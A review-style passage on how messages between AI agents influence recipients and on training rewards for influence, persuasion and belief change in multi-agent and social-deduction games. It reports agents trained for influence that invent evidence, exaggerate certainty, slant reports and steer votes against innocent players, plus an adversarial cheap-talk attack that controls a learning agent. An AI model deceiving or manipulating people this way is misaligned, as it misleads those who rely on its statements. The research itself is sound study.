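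These definitions are loose, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge, and *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement. A single message with a tiny effect satisfies it, so the size of the influence is more informative than whether there is any.

### A change of belief and a change of action

The influence formula works equally well for B's beliefs as for its action probabilities, but the results can be very different. A message can shift a confident recipient's belief a long way without changing what it does, as when B was 95% sure of a red lamp and then heard "green". A message can also change what an undecided recipient does while barely shifting its belief. Suppose that B's belief in red goes from 0.5 to 0.55 after "red" and to 0.45 after "green", and that B always presses the more likely colour. If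 A sends the two words equally often, each has an influence of only 0.007 bits on B's belief but 1 bit on its action.

Measuring a change in belief requires some access to the recipient's beliefs. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) describes a listener network with a separate internal belief state, which a decoder can turn into a picture. The pictures show what the listener has learned to associate with each symbol, such as being at the end of the left corridor. Another measurement shows how strongly the symbols affect the listener's actions.

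### Shuffled, mismatched and blank messages

Experimenters usually replace messages in bulk and measure how much worse the recipient does. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) tests a game in which a sender sees a private target and a recipient has to identify it from discrete symbols alone. Across six runs of 100,000 decisions each, the recipient's accuracy was 0.999 with the true messages, 0.503 with shuffled ones and 0.500 with none. When only the message was replaced, the recipient's action probability changed by 0.998 on average.

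A recipient with no other source of information can be right 99.9% of the time only by using the messages, so shuffling here mainly checks that there is no other source. This matters because in a version of the game that Liu abandoned, a control meant to hide the target concealed its label but left an image from which the network could still recover the information. Liu also found that mutual information can mislead when the messages are long and varied. An estimate based on whole messages was a perfect 1 bit, because a message that appears only once in a record seems to perfectly predict the action that followed it.

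Any consistent code would pass the shuffling test, so the test doesn't show what the symbols mean. Liu does not claim that people could interpret the symbols, that the symbols combine as words do, or that other agents would behave the same way.

Replacing one fact gives a better idea of what a message contains. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. The sender's internal state is compressed into four lists of 128 numbers, which the recipient receives while still working out its answer. Only the modules that encode and decode the messages were trained, and the language models stayed fixed.

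The researchers used three tasks. In the first, the agents had to follow a chain of lookup facts split between them. When the researchers replaced a fact held by the sender, the recipient changed its answer in 89% of cases, and in 73% it gave the answer that followed from the new fact. In the second task, one agent knew which of ten entries it needed and the other had the table, so the agents had to exchange a request and a reply. The third used science questions from the QASC dataset, and each agent received one of the two supporting facts.

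In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested messages made from a language model's KV cache, the intermediate results it stores as it reads. In one task, the sender saw four made-up pairings of names and code words, and the recipient had to say which name went with a given word. The other tasks were standard benchmarks, including medical exam questions, that the recipient could attempt on its own. The table shows the recipient's accuracy. "Blank" means that the researchers set every number in the cache to zero.

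| Task | True message | Message from another example | No message, or a blank one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private target (Liu) | 99.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Lookup chain (Gazzaev and colleagues) | 72.9% | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Request and reply (Gazzaev and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Science questions (Gazzaev and colleagues) | 80.8% | 46.8% | 72.6% |
| Made-up pairings (Cheng and colleagues) | 100% | 11.1% | 1.8% (blank) |
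| Medical exam questions (Cheng and colleagues) | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% (blank) |

On the science questions, the recipient scored 34 points higher with the true message than with a mismatched one, but only 8 points higher than with no message. The first gap shows how strongly the recipient's answers depend on the message's content, and the second shows how much the message helps. A recipient that relies on its messages does worse with a wrong one than with none. In the task with made-up pairings, a recipient given the cache from another example scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names, because it often gave the other example's correct answer.

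The medical questions show why a blank message makes a poor comparison. Blanking the cache lowered the score by almost 15 points, but a cache from a different question did almost as well as the right one. Most of the drop therefore probably didn't come from losing what the sender had worked out about the question. Lowe and colleagues had warned that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a string of zeros can disrupt one even if the messages it replaces contained nothing useful. A message from another example avoids this problem because it has the same form as the real one and differs only in content.

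These results don't automatically carry over to other tasks. Gazzaev and colleagues trained their modules separately for each task, and their first attempt to reuse the modules on different tasks showed no detectable benefit. Cheng and colleagues applied the made-up pairings test to two other systems that pass caches between models. One transferred a little of the private information, and they detected no transfer in the other.

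A message's influence also depends on when it is sent. On the science questions, a single message just before the recipient's decision gave 87.8% accuracy, against 80.8% for four rounds of messages. In the request-and-reply task, a single late message gave only 10.8%, because the other agent hadn't received the request in time to look up the answer. Testing a message at only one moment can therefore miss influence it would have had at another.

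A message's overall effect can also be close to zero because two larger effects cancel out. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested cache messages between copies of Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. Adding messages from other problems lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and using the right messages instead recovered 5.2, leaving a net loss of 1 point. The recipient did at least as well with a message it had generated itself using the same amount of computation, so there was no sign that a separate sender was needed. These figures come from 100 problems, run three times. Cheng and colleagues tested the same model on 500 problems, with five runs of a slightly different set-up, and found that accuracy was only 1.5 points higher with the right message than with a mismatched one, so the 5.2-point figure may be too high.

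Another problem is that any added text can affect a language model, whatever it is about. In their replays, Lorè and colleagues compared the partner's real message with unrelated filler text. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the real message lowered the expected switching rate by 13 points compared with no message, and the filler lowered it by 7. When they presented the same filler as the partner's message, the rate rose by 8 points. For Falcon 3 7B, the filler had about as much effect as the real message. Comparing the real message only with no message would have credited the partner's words with an effect that filler text could produce.

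## Rewarding agents for influencing others

An agent that can measure its influence can also learn to increase it. Jaques and colleagues made their influence measure part of the reward that trains an agent:

r = αe + βc

Here e is the reward from the task, c is the agent's total influence on the other agents at that step, and the weights α and β set how much each counts. With α = 1 and β = 2, an agent that earns one point from the task and has 0.53 bits of influence on one other agent receives a reward of 1 + 2 × 0.53 = 2.06. Researchers call a reward like c *intrinsic* because it comes from the training method rather than the task.

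The term c does not depend on whether the change helps anyone. But because a rare message counts as more influential than a frequent one, the reward discourages an agent from settling on a single signal.

### Signalling through movement

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games where each apple an agent collects is worth one point. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while it is cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when there are more of them nearby, so agents that strip a patch leave little for later. Agents can also fire a beam. The agent that fires loses 1 point, and any agent hit loses 50. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by letting others do the cleaning or hold back from harvesting, but every agent does better when more of them cooperate.

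In the first experiment, only some of the agents earned the influence reward. These influencers chose their actions first, and the other agents could take those actions into account even when the influencer was out of sight. The training program could use the other agents' networks to compute how each would have responded to a different action. A comparison group could see the same actions but earned nothing for influence. Seeing the actions helped somewhat, and adding the influence reward eventually led to significantly higher totals in both games.

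One influencer in Cleanup, shown in purple, moved only when it was going for an apple, while the other agents wandered as they waited for apples to grow. When the purple agent set off towards an apple that a yellow agent couldn't see, the yellow agent changed its plans, because the movement meant there was an apple in that direction. Another time, an agent that had been cleaning the river couldn't see whether any apples had grown. The purple agent could see the whole patch and turned away from it, which showed there were none. Nobody had given the agents this code. Standing still most of the time also made the purple agent's movements rarer, and so more influential under the formula.

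In the best setting for Cleanup, though, the recipients also earned a reward for being influenced, which gave them a reason unrelated to apples to respond to the purple agent. Jaques and colleagues dropped this extra reward in their other two experiments.

### Influence through a message channel

In the second experiment, every agent also sent a symbol at each step, which all the others received at the next step. Each agent's network had one output for actions and another for symbols. The action output learned only from the task reward, while the symbol output learned from the combined reward r, with c now measuring how much the symbol changed the other agents' actions. In the comparison group, both outputs learned from the task reward. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples for most of training.

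The best setting for Cleanup gave the reward from apples no weight (α = 0) in training the symbol output. The agents therefore learned what to send only from how much it changed what others did, though they still learned how to act from the apples they collected. In Harvest, the best setting was α = 1.

Influence was concentrated in a few moments, exceeding an agent's own mean in less than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues conclude that recipients listened selectively, when a message was relevant enough to act on. In those moments, the mutual information between a symbol and the recipient's next action was high, whereas agents without the influence reward showed almost none. That contrast is partly a result of how the steps were selected, because mutual information is average influence, and choosing the most influential steps tends to raise it. A measure without this problem is how consistently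 an agent's symbols match its own actions. Agents trained for influence were more consistent, for instance using the same symbol whenever they did the same thing.

Across 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points, agents that were more influenced by others' messages tended to earn more from the task, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful but doesn't establish that they were. Settings that make a network learn well could produce agents that are both better at collecting apples and more responsive to all their inputs, including messages. Replacing the messages while keeping the trained agents the same would separate the two explanations.

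### A learned model of the other agents

The first two experiments relied on access to the recipients' networks, which independent agents wouldn't have. In the third experiment, each agent had an additional network that learned to predict the other agents' next actions from their previous actions and from what the agent itself could see. The agent computed its own reward by giving this network the action it had taken, then the actions it could have taken instead, and comparing the predictions, so it didn't need to see another agent's policy or rewards.

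An agent with a poor model of the others can earn a reward for influence it doesn't have. To limit such errors, agents earned the reward only for influencing agents they could see, whose actions they could predict more accurately. Jaques and colleagues point out that this could also encourage agents to stay close together. Learning to predict the others helped even without the influence reward, perhaps by giving the network a better internal description of the game. Agents with the reward still did consistently better.

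The table gives the total reward the group collected at the end of training. "Inequity aversion" is an earlier method that penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from those of the group. It requires agents to see each other's rewards.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
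| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than the task reward alone, but they outscored inequity aversion in only three of the six comparisons. The version with a learned model was the best in Cleanup and the weakest of the three in Harvest. Each figure comes from five random starts with the best settings found in a search. For Harvest, the researchers excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had very high totals because one fewer agent was depleting the apples.

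The influence reward is related to *empowerment*, an intrinsic reward for a single agent that equals the mutual information between its actions and the future state of its environment. An agent in a room with several open doors has more empowerment than one in a locked cell. Jaques and colleagues describe social influence as empowerment over another agent's actions. In a small test, one agent could open a box in which another was trapped, or eat from an endless supply of apples. A free agent can respond in more ways than a trapped one, so opening the box allowed more influence. Agents trained on the task reward never opened it, while those with the influence reward did so in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps.

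Empowerment over others doesn't always lead to helpful behaviour. Jaques and colleagues cite work by Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius on video game opponents that maximise the mutual information between their own actions and the player's future state. These opponents tended to stay near the player. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent's actions could influence others non-cooperatively, for example by getting in their way, but argue that messages are different.

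### Whether influential messages must be useful

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A message only adds a symbol to what the recipient observes, so the recipient is free to ignore it.
2. Only the task reward trains the recipient's choice of actions.
3. The recipient will therefore change its action in response to a message only if the message contains information that helps it earn task reward.
4. A sender that influences the recipient through messages must therefore be giving it useful information.

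The first two premises hold by design in the second experiment. The third is a claim about what training produces, and it is plausible if the recipient has plenty of experience with the sender. Jaques and colleagues add that agents who meet repeatedly have nothing to gain from sending unreliable messages, because they would lose their influence over time. They note that this may not hold for one-shot interactions.

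The lamp game shows why rewarding influence may not make a sender truthful. Suppose B has learned from truthful senders to press the button they name with probability 0.95. It then meets, only once, a new sender that knows the lamp's colour and sends "red" and "green" equally often. B presses the right button 95% of the time if the new sender is truthful, and 5% of the time if it always names the wrong colour. The influence reward is the same in both cases, because each word has an influence of 0.71 bits whether it is true or false. Only B's later learning could make the sender prefer the truth, and B has no later encounter to learn from.

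Imperfect training is a problem even when agents meet often. A neural network has to learn to ignore an input, and because it uses the same parameters in many situations, changing how it handles one input can affect how it handles others. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage this allows in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*. Their adversary could only append deterministic messages to what a learning agent observed. It couldn't hide true information, alter the environment or the rewards, or see the agent's actions. It could still harm the agent's performance by interfering with how its network learned, and it could choose messages during training that let it control the agent's behaviour afterwards. When the aim was to help the agent, the same method produced messages that improved its learning. The agent was free in principle to ignore the messages, and its reward came only from the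 task, but the third step of the argument failed because its learning algorithm couldn't fully learn to ignore them.

A well-trained recipient can also have good reason to follow slanted messages. In the earlier version of the lamp game, A earns a point whenever B presses red and slants its reports towards "red". B still does best to press the button A names, which makes it right 68% of the time, compared with 50% without messages and 80% with honest ones. The messages are therefore useful on average, as the argument predicts, although on green days they lead B to press the wrong button 42% of the time.

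The influence reward does little to discourage this. If B always presses the button A names, A's average influence is 1 bit when it reports honestly and 0.97 bits when it shades its reports towards red. Shading raises the share of red presses from 50% to 60%, so A gains 0.1 points per day from the task and loses 0.03 bits of influence. This is worthwhile unless β is more than about 3.4 times α. With α = 0, as in the best Cleanup setting, A would have no reason to shade its reports towards red. It would also have no reason to prefer an accurate code to an inaccurate one, except that accuracy may affect whether B responds.

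At best, the argument shows that a recipient does better by listening to a sender than by ignoring it, and it considers only the recipient's own reward. In Harvest, a message revealing where the last apples are would help the agent that picks them, but it would hurt the whole group if the patch then failed to grow back.

### Later tests and other influence rewards

The influence reward gives a sender no guidance while the recipient ignores every message. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes how agents can get stuck at this point. If the sender chooses symbols at random, the recipient should ignore them, and the sender then has no reason to choose them differently. Agents often failed to use their channel at all, even in games where they shared every reward.

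Eccles and colleagues therefore rewarded both agents for using the channel. They rewarded the speaker for sending different messages in different situations and the listener for being influenced by them, which they measured by comparing the listener's action probabilities given the actual messages with those given blank ones. They did not expect these incentives to produce good communication directly, because most ways of letting messages affect one's actions are unhelpful, particularly before the speaker has developed a good code. They wanted the agents to start using the channel so that the task reward could then improve the code. Agents trained this way learned to communicate more consistently in a treasure-hunting game. Eccles and colleagues also tried the social influence reward, in a version with access to the recipients' policies, and saw no significant gain in task reward.

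A master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested intrinsic rewards in Cleanup and Harvest again, this time with a reward that combined curiosity and empowerment and a different learning algorithm, PPO. It found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results, and PPO failed in Harvest with or without them. This is weak evidence against the original finding because the thesis did not tune the training settings, whereas Jaques and colleagues searched widely for good ones.

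Other researchers have also rewarded influence, but changed which kind is rewarded. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, rewarded an agent for actions expected to bring its teammates' performance closer to their targets. They combined this with a reward for trying new combinations of actions, and compared their method with the original social influence reward on two tasks. In the first, two agents had to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. Their method scored 147, compared with 87 for the original reward. In the second, both agents had to get through a door into the same small room, which required one of them to hold a switch. Their method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the original reward. The original reward also gave much less consistent results between runs. But because the new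 method changed two things, these scores don't show how much of the gain came from directing influence towards teammates' goals.

In *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025), the agent being influenced decides what to reward. It rewards peers for influencing it to reach states it hasn't seen before.

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for cooperative teams, is the most direct response to the problem of harmful influence. The paper gives the example of several agents chasing prey. One agent moves aside, which has no immediate effect but lets a teammate reach a better position a few steps later. Another cuts across a teammate's path, which greatly changes the teammate's route and lets the prey escape. A reward for immediate influence would favour the second agent. MAGIC differs from such a reward in two ways.

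First, it uses a learned model of the environment to predict how the game would continue for several steps after the agent's actual action and after several alternatives. All the agents respond to the predicted states, so an action's effects can spread through their later choices. The influence score c is the average difference between the teammates' predicted futures after the actual action and after the alternatives, so it reflects where teammates end up and not just their action probabilities at the next step.

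Second, MAGIC multiplies this score by a number κ between 0 and 1, which increases with the *advantage* of the team's latest step:

advantage = reward now + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

The value of a state is the total task reward the team can expect from it, and γ is the discount factor. If the team's prospects have improved more than expected, κ is high and the agent keeps most of its influence reward; if they have got worse, κ is low. Suppose two actions each have an influence score of 2, and κ is 0.9 after stepping aside and 0.1 after blocking a teammate. Before any further weighting, the influence reward is 1.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second.

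Yu and colleagues report average improvements over leading earlier methods of 26.9% on three tasks with simulated particles and 10.1% on a set of battles from the video game StarCraft. The filter is still crude because every agent gets the same κ at a given step, so an agent that disrupts one teammate can keep its reward if the others happen to do well at that moment. The method also needs a reward that the whole team shares, so it has no direct equivalent for agents with conflicting interests.

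*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) drops the reward for influence. Its method, CREDIT, replays a complete game twice, once with a request for information and once without. The request earns credit only if the information improves the later reward by more than the reward lost in getting it. The training cases come in matched sets in which agents start with identical prompts, but different hidden options are unsafe in each case. No fixed rule based on the prompt alone can solve every case in a set, so agents have to obtain and use the missing information.

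### Rewarding a speaker for moving beliefs towards the truth

When the training program knows the right answer, it can reward a speaker for moving others towards that answer. Sarkar and colleagues did this with the crewmates in their Among Us game, using the votes that the game program asks for between messages. B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter, and the speaker's reward for a message is

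reward = B after − B before

Suppose three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to the true imposter, so that their sum, B, is 1.2. If a message raises each probability by 0.2, B rises to 1.8 and the speaker earns 0.6. If the message instead turns suspicion on an innocent player and B falls to 0.9, the speaker loses 0.3. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues is never negative, so it would be positive for both messages. Imposters trained with the opposite sign, so they were rewarded for lowering B.

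The speaking reward works only if crewmates update their beliefs sensibly, so Sarkar and colleagues also trained them to listen. After each message, a *listening loss* penalised each crewmate by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the true imposter. They then compared versions of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with different combinations of these signals:

- Without training for the game, this model and a larger one with 7 billion parameters both won less than 20% of games as crewmates.
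- Training on wins and completed tasks improved results significantly, but the crewmates were poor at identifying imposters. Even a model that started with this ability soon lost it and voted at random.
- Adding the listening loss improved the win rate dramatically.
- Adding the speaking reward as well gave twice the win rate of training on game rewards alone, but most of that gain was already there with listening.

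The extra gain from the speaking reward was relatively small, because crewmates trained only to play and listen already shared their suspicions in coherent sentences. Learning to predict the imposter seems to have improved what they said as well as how they interpreted others. So the doubled win rate is stronger evidence for training agents to form accurate beliefs from a discussion than for rewarding them for influence.

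The trained crewmates often accused the imposter directly, and simply naming a player tended to make others more likely to vote against it. The crewmates also made up evidence. Sarkar and colleagues report that they often said whatever would be most convincing to get the right player ejected, with a typical claim being that a player had been seen leaving the room where the body lay. The researchers couldn't tell whether the false statements came from the reward or from a small model's failure to recall details accurately, and they don't know if larger models would do the same.

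The reward gives speakers a reason to invent evidence because it depends only on what listeners end up believing. If an invented sighting raises B by 0.6 and an honest "I was in another room" raises it by 0.1, the invented sighting gets six times the reward.

It also rewards exaggeration when the speaker is unsure. Suppose a listener gives each of three suspects a probability of one third, while the speaker is 70% sure that Green is the imposter and gives each of the others 15%. If the listener adopts the speaker's beliefs, the probability it gives the true imposter will on average be 0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.535, an expected gain of 0.20. If the speaker convinces the listener that Green is certainly guilty, the average is 0.70 and the expected gain is 0.37, although the listener will be completely wrong 30% of the time. The listening loss uses a logarithm, which heavily penalises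 misplaced certainty. If the speaker were rewarded by the change in the logarithm of the listener's probability, it would maximise its expected reward, given its own beliefs, by passing on its actual uncertainty. Listeners who learn that accusers exaggerate can also discount their accusations.

A reward for identifying the imposter can also lead agents to stop talking. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the imposter, who was the only one speaking. This strategy won nearly every game against imposters that hadn't adapted to it, but it would fail if the imposter knew to stay silent or a single crewmate spoke. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the silence by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. They then trained crewmates and imposters against each other over several rounds. The imposters learned to copy the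 crewmates' way of talking and accuse others in return, but the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

### Learning to read others and learning to influence them

Sarkar and colleagues trained their agents in listening and speaking together. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained the two skills separately in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They call the skills social reading (inferring hidden roles and predicting what others will do) and social influence (changing others' decisions). Their main games were Avalon, where players with secret loyalties vote on which team to send on missions, and versions of Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out hidden wolves.

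The first experiments rewarded only winning and trained one model while the other players stayed fixed. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point and ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. A player can reason well and still lose, or win because of others' mistakes, so the final result is weak evidence of which messages were good.

The reading reward compared the model's stated guesses with the true roles. Zhang and colleagues rewarded influence in two tasks. In One Night Werewolf, the model played the Minion, who knows the wolf and wins if the wolf survives. It chose an innocent player as a target and earned a reward if the others voted for that player and not for the wolf. In Avalon, the model tried to get a proposed team approved or rejected. The other players voted once without its message and again after reading it, and the reward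 depended on the final result and on how many votes had moved in the intended direction.

The table shows the change over training. The Avalon reading run for DeepSeek-7B was unfinished, so the table leaves it out.

| Model | Reading accuracy, Avalon | Reading accuracy, Werewolf | Votes for the Minion's target | Intended result in team votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 | +11.8% | +21.3% |
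| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 | +3.2% | +12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 | +2.1% | +10.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +5.8% | +18.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | – | 0.29 to 0.38 | +28.7% | +16.3% |

Every completed run improved, but steering votes as the Minion was the least reliable skill. It required the model to choose a believable target, make a case against it and get several others to act on that case. DeepSeek-7B gained the most at steering votes and among the least at identifying roles in Werewolf, so the first skill doesn't seem to depend closely on the second.

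The Avalon measurement compares an agent's vote after a message with its vote without one. Some of the difference may come from receiving any message at all, as the earlier tests with filler text showed, or from being asked to vote twice. But the improvement over training suggests that the models also learned something about which messages influence votes.

In a separate test without any training, Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions given to villagers in Werewolf. Some had to write down their beliefs about hidden roles, some had to plan how to influence the others, and some had to do both. For Qwen3-4B, writing down beliefs raised the villagers' win rate from 21% to 30%, planning influence alone lowered it to 12%, and doing both raised it to 34%. The researchers suggest that an agent with mistaken suspicions does more damage when it gets others to share them. Doing both gave the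 highest win rate for all five models, but planning influence alone lowered the win rate only for Qwen3-4B. For GLM-4-9B, all the differences were within three percentage points.

The last step was to train on whole games with both rewards. One model controlled all the players on a side and earned rewards for identifying roles, for getting others to vote as it intended, and for useful events such as ejecting a wolf. For villagers, influence counted when it moved votes towards a wolf, so this reward used the true answer (which players were wolves), as Sarkar and colleagues' reward did. Winning was not part of the reward, but win rates rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player version, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. The trained villagers also won between 72% and 96% of nine-player games against nine different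 models playing the wolves.

These runs combined all the rewards, so they don't show how much the influence reward contributed. The other villagers were copies of the same model, and shared habits of reasoning and wording may have made them easier to influence. Other kinds of players might not find the same messages convincing. The opponents varied in the later tests, but the trained model always played the villagers.

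Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion can make an agent more influential without making it more truthful, and that rewarding agreement alone may teach conformity. They recommend checking separately whether an agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a good purpose. Their Minion would pass the first two checks by knowing who the wolf is and persuading the villagers to eject someone else.

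## Predicting what a message will do to the recipient's beliefs

Influence rewards teach a sender which kinds of message tend to change what others do. A sender with a model of its recipient can instead work out the effect of a particular message before sending it. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, gave a rule for choosing messages this way. A message is worth the expected reward it adds for its sender:

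value of message = U(sender's best action after sending it) − U(sender's best action without it)

where U is the sender's expected reward. The sender chooses the message with the highest value, and stays silent if no message has a positive one.

In the example, robots A and B gather information from two observation points. An observation from P1 is worth 2 points and one from P2 is worth 4. A is closer to P1, so it loses 1 point for travelling there and 2 for travelling to P2. B is closer to P2, so its deductions are reversed. Each robot's reward is the total value of the observations the two robots make, minus its own travel deduction. The table shows A's reward.

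| | B goes to P1 | B goes to P2 | B stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes to P1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A goes to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Trees stand between B and P2, so A thinks there is only a 10% chance that B knows about P2. A predicts B's choice by assuming that B doesn't know A's plan and treats A's options as equally likely. If B knows about P2, it expects 3.67 points from going there, more than from any other option. If B knows only about P1, it stays put, because it would lose as many points getting to P1 as it would gain from the observation. A therefore expects a 90% chance that B will stay put, and A's best choice is to go to P2 for 2 points.

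Now suppose A can tell B about P2, and B is sure to understand and believe it. B will go to P2, so A can go to P1 and expect 5 points, which makes the message worth 3. If B has only an even chance of understanding, A expects 3.2 points and the message is worth 1.2. If the chance is below one in six, A should still go to P2, where it gets 2 points whether or not B understands, so the message is worth nothing.

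Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's example of a worthless message is a report of the temperature at the centre of Alpha Centauri. The recipient learns something, but nobody's decision changes. A message can also have negative value. If there were no trees, A could count on B going to P2 and expect 5 points. But if A announced that it was going to P2 and B believed this, B would no longer have a reason to go there, and A could expect at most 4 points.

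The rule is based only on a message's immediate effect. A question is useful only if it gets an answer, which a self-interested agent might not give, so Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee find that questions and requests lose much of their usual function.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To plan further ahead, A has to track how B's beliefs change. The *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, does this by giving A beliefs about B as well as about the physical world. A's belief is a probability distribution over *interactive states*, each of which consists of a physical state and a model of B. The model includes B's belief and its *frame*, which is made up of B's rewards, its possible actions and observations, and how it thinks the world works. For example, "the lamp is red and B is 80% sure it is red" is one interactive state, and "the lamp is red and B is 80% sure it is green"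 is another.

B's belief may in turn be about A, so the definition proceeds by levels:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical world only.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent.
- A level-2 agent can also consider level-1 models, and so on.

No agent can model another as more sophisticated than itself. Behavioural game theorists use a similar hierarchy, called *level-k reasoning*, to describe players who each assume their opponents think fewer steps ahead than they do.

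A puzzle that Gmytrasiewicz cites shows why nested beliefs matter for communication. Cheryl's birthday is one of ten dates: May 15, 16 or 19, June 17 or 18, July 14 or 16, or August 14, 15 or 17. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date, but knows that Bernard doesn't either. This rules out May and June, because May 19 and June 18 fall on days that appear only once in the list, and either day would have told Bernard the date. Bernard then says he now knows, which rules out the 14th. Albert says he knows too, so the month can't be August, which still has two possible dates. The birthday is July 16. Neither of them mentioned a month or a day, and a listener who didn't model what each of them knew would have learned nothing about the date.

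### Updating on a message

Gmytrasiewicz's *communicative* interactive POMDP adds messages to this model. At each step, an agent chooses a message along with its action, and receives one along with its observation. Either message can be empty. A message gives probabilities for something the agents have beliefs about, such as "the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6", and need not match what the sender believes. An agent plans by searching through possible sequences of actions and messages, so a message can be valuable for what it makes possible several steps later.

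Suppose B has just received message m from A, having sent message n one step earlier. Let s be the physical state, θ B's model of A, and a the two agents' actions, with a prime marking the new values. B's belief in each new interactive state is proportional to

Σ b(s, θ) × P(m, a_A | θ) × T(s′ | s, a) × O_B(o_B | s′, a) × O_A(o_A | s′, a) × τ(θ′ | θ, a_A, o_A, m, n)

where the sum runs over the earlier states and models, A's possible actions a_A and A's possible observations o_A. The terms are:

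- b(s, θ) is what B believed before.
- P(m, a_A | θ) is how likely A was to send this message and take this action if B's model of it is right.
- T is how likely the world was to change in this way.
- O_B is how likely B's own observation was.
- O_A is how likely A was to observe o_A. B can't see A's observations, so it has to consider each possibility.
- τ is 1 if A's model would have become θ′ after that observation and those messages, and 0 otherwise.

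B's message n appears only in the last term. It changes what A believes and has no direct effect on the physical world. The formula assumes that every message arrives intact and that A's frame stays the same.

The second term measures A's sincerity, and Gmytrasiewicz derives it from A's interests:

P(m, a | θ) = exp[λ U(m, a)] / Σ exp[λ U(m′, a′)]

This is a *softmax*, a formula that gives higher probabilities to options with higher expected reward. If λ is zero, A chooses at random. As λ grows, A becomes more likely to choose the best option.

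Suppose the lamp is green, A knows this, and A expects B to press whichever button A names with probability 0.95. If both robots score when B presses the right button, saying "green" is worth 0.95 to A and saying "red" is worth 0.05. With λ = 5, A says "green" 99% of the time. If A instead scores whenever B presses red, the two values swap and A says "red" 99% of the time. Because A would say "red" just as often if the lamp were red, a recipient that knew A's rewards would learn nothing about the lamp from the word.

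### Three reports instead of three growls

The Tiger game, where growls come from the tiger's side 60% of the time, shows how this update lets two sincere partners reach a belief of 0.94 at the fifth step instead of the eighth. After its first growl from the left, an agent considers four interactive states:

| Tiger | Partner's belief in "left" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Left | 0.4 | 0.24 |
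| Right | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The partner then reports a belief of 0.6. A sincere partner sends this message only if it is true, so the agent rules out the second and fourth rows. Rescaling the probabilities of the other two gives 0.69 for left and 0.31 for right. The second growl the agent heard then raises its belief in "left" to 0.77.

Each growl from the left multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The agent's belief therefore depends only on how many separate growls it knows about:

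| Step | Agent's own growls | Partner's growls it has inferred | Total | Belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.94 |

At step 4, the partner reports a belief of 0.77, based on three growls. The partner heard two of them itself and learned of the third, the first growl the agent heard, from the agent's message. The agent has already counted that growl and the first one the partner heard, so only one growl in the report is new to it. If the agent counted all three as new, its belief would rise to 0.94, when the evidence supports only 0.88.

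The agent also has to predict what its partner will do. If they open the door to the gold together, each earns 20 points, but if they open different doors, each loses 100. An agent that opens a door while the other listens earns 9 points if it finds the gold and loses 101 if it finds the tiger. If the agent believes there is a 0.88 probability that the gold is behind the right-hand door, opening that door alone loses 3.8 points on average. At 0.94, opening it alone gains 2.9 points on average, and opening it together gains 16.1. The reports help with both problems, because they also make the partner less likely to open the wrong door.

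This sequence is favourable. If the tiger is on the left, all seven growls come from the left less than 3% of the time. The example shows how the update works, but not how much two agents would gain on average.

### Where the nesting stops

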